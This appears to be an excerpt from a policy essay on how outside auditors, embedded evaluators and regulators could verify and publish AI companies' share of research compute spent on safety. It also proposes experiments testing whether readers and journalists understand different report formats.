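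The next step is to check how the company sorted the jobs. Chan and colleagues suggest using one classifier to tag jobs that staff submit to a computing cluster and another to tag logs of internal agents and chatbots. An auditor shouldn't rely on the company's classifiers alone. People outside the company could re-sort a random sample, weighted toward larger jobs, without seeing the company's labels.

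Suppose the auditor checks 1,000 jobs that the invented company labelled as safety and 1,000 that it did not. Weighted by size, 10% of the safety jobs turn out to belong elsewhere, and 0.5% of the others turn out to be safety work. The corrected share of research compute is:

(4% × 0.90) + (96% × 0.005) ≈ 4.1%

The errors nearly cancel out. The company rarely mislabelled its other work, but that work uses so much more compute that a 0.5% error there matters about as much as a 10% error among the safety jobs. Sampling error gives the invented report its uncertainty range of roughly 3.7% to 4.5%. If the auditor had drawn 2,000 jobs from the whole log without separating the two groups, the range would have been about twice as wide.

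The range for sampling error doesn't cover disagreement about what a job was for. Two people should independently categorize some of the same jobs, and the auditor should publish how often they agreed. If they agreed on only 80%, the disputed jobs could affect the estimate much more than sampling error. The auditor should also look closely at jobs that changed category since the previous year, where relabelling is most likely. Finally, the auditor should trace some safety results to see whether product teams used them.

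An embedded evaluator, meaning an outsider who works inside the company for months, could do some of this as the jobs run. They can ask a researcher the same day what an experiment is for, while an auditor who arrives the following spring has to rely on the records. They can also notice when managers turn down a safety team's request for chips. But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for that long may become reluctant to embarrass them, and the company controls what evaluators can see. Replacing evaluators regularly and letting them publish without the company's approval would reduce both problems.

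Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate how far they have automated research, for fear that governments will intervene. Companies are tempted to overstate their safety spending. In both cases, outside organisations could help by corroborating the figures or collecting the data themselves with standard methods.

### Publication, confidential filing and aggregates

Companies will object that such a report gives away commercial secrets. Chan and colleagues rate data on compute use as highly sensitive because it reveals how productive a company's research is and how its resources compare with its rivals'. They note that many leading developers stopped disclosing the compute for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in 2024. They recommend confidential reporting to governments, which might therefore use industry-wide totals.

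If companies reported their figures confidentially to a regulator, it could compare companies, ask about shortfalls and keep the details from competitors. But donors and the public wouldn't see the figures and couldn't tell whether the regulator had acted on them. California's regulator, for example, had known about PG&E's underspending long before the San Bruno explosion.

Industry totals would tell the public something, but they can hide how little the largest developer spends on safety. Suppose three developers each have $10 billion of research compute and give 10% of it to safety, while a fourth has $70 billion and gives 2%. The industry's share is 4.4%, and outsiders couldn't tell from it that the largest developer gives only 2%. Totals also don't always keep each company's figure secret. If only two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

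It would probably work best for companies to publish the share of resources they devote to safety, their staff numbers, their definitions and the percentage of the plan they delivered, and to file the dollar amounts and the detailed breakdown of jobs with a regulator. A company could show growth without revealing the size of its budget by publishing an index. The invented company's safety compute and total research compute would both go from 100 in year two (restated) to 120 in year three. The case for secrecy is weaker for a company that sells stock to the public, since its accounts, like Anthropic's, already have to show much of what it spends.

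Publishing figures in the same format would still encourage people to rank companies that aren't comparable. Chan and colleagues warn that developers may organise their research differently and define the same category differently. One remedy would be to give every company the same 200 descriptions of invented projects and publish how each company classifies them. If one company called 60 of them safety work and another only 40, readers would know that the first defined safety work more broadly. This wouldn't correct for differences in how dangerous the companies' models are.

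The report also costs money to produce. A large developer already tracks its computing jobs to control costs, but a start-up with thirty employees may not. A reporting requirement could apply only to developers above a revenue threshold, as the main duties in California's SB 53 do.

### Testing the format

A longer report may not leave readers better informed. Researchers could test this by randomly giving about 1,600 adults one of four versions of the same information: a single sentence like those in press reports, the table of numbers alone, both tables, or both tables with perspective sentences. With 400 people in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 50% to 60%.

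The participants would answer questions with known answers, such as what the 4% is a share of, whether safety's share rose from one year to the next under the same definition, whether the company spent what it had planned, and whether the report shows that the company's models are safer than last year's. Each question should offer "can't tell" as an option, and the researchers should count it separately from wrong answers, because someone who knows that a figure is missing hasn't misread anything.

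A format could also do well by making people suspicious of everything. To check for this, the researchers should give half of each group a version in which the share really did rise under the same definition. If those who saw the full report failed to notice the rise, the extra detail would have made them more sceptical without making them better informed. They could also repeat the questions after six weeks to see what people remembered.

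Most people will never open the report, so the researchers should also test how journalists describe it. They could ask sixty journalists to write a hundred words from either a company's press statement or the full report, then count how many named the wrong total or left out the period. If the full report didn't reduce those mistakes, companies could put the share, its total and the period into one sentence at the top and test whether journalists copied it correctly.
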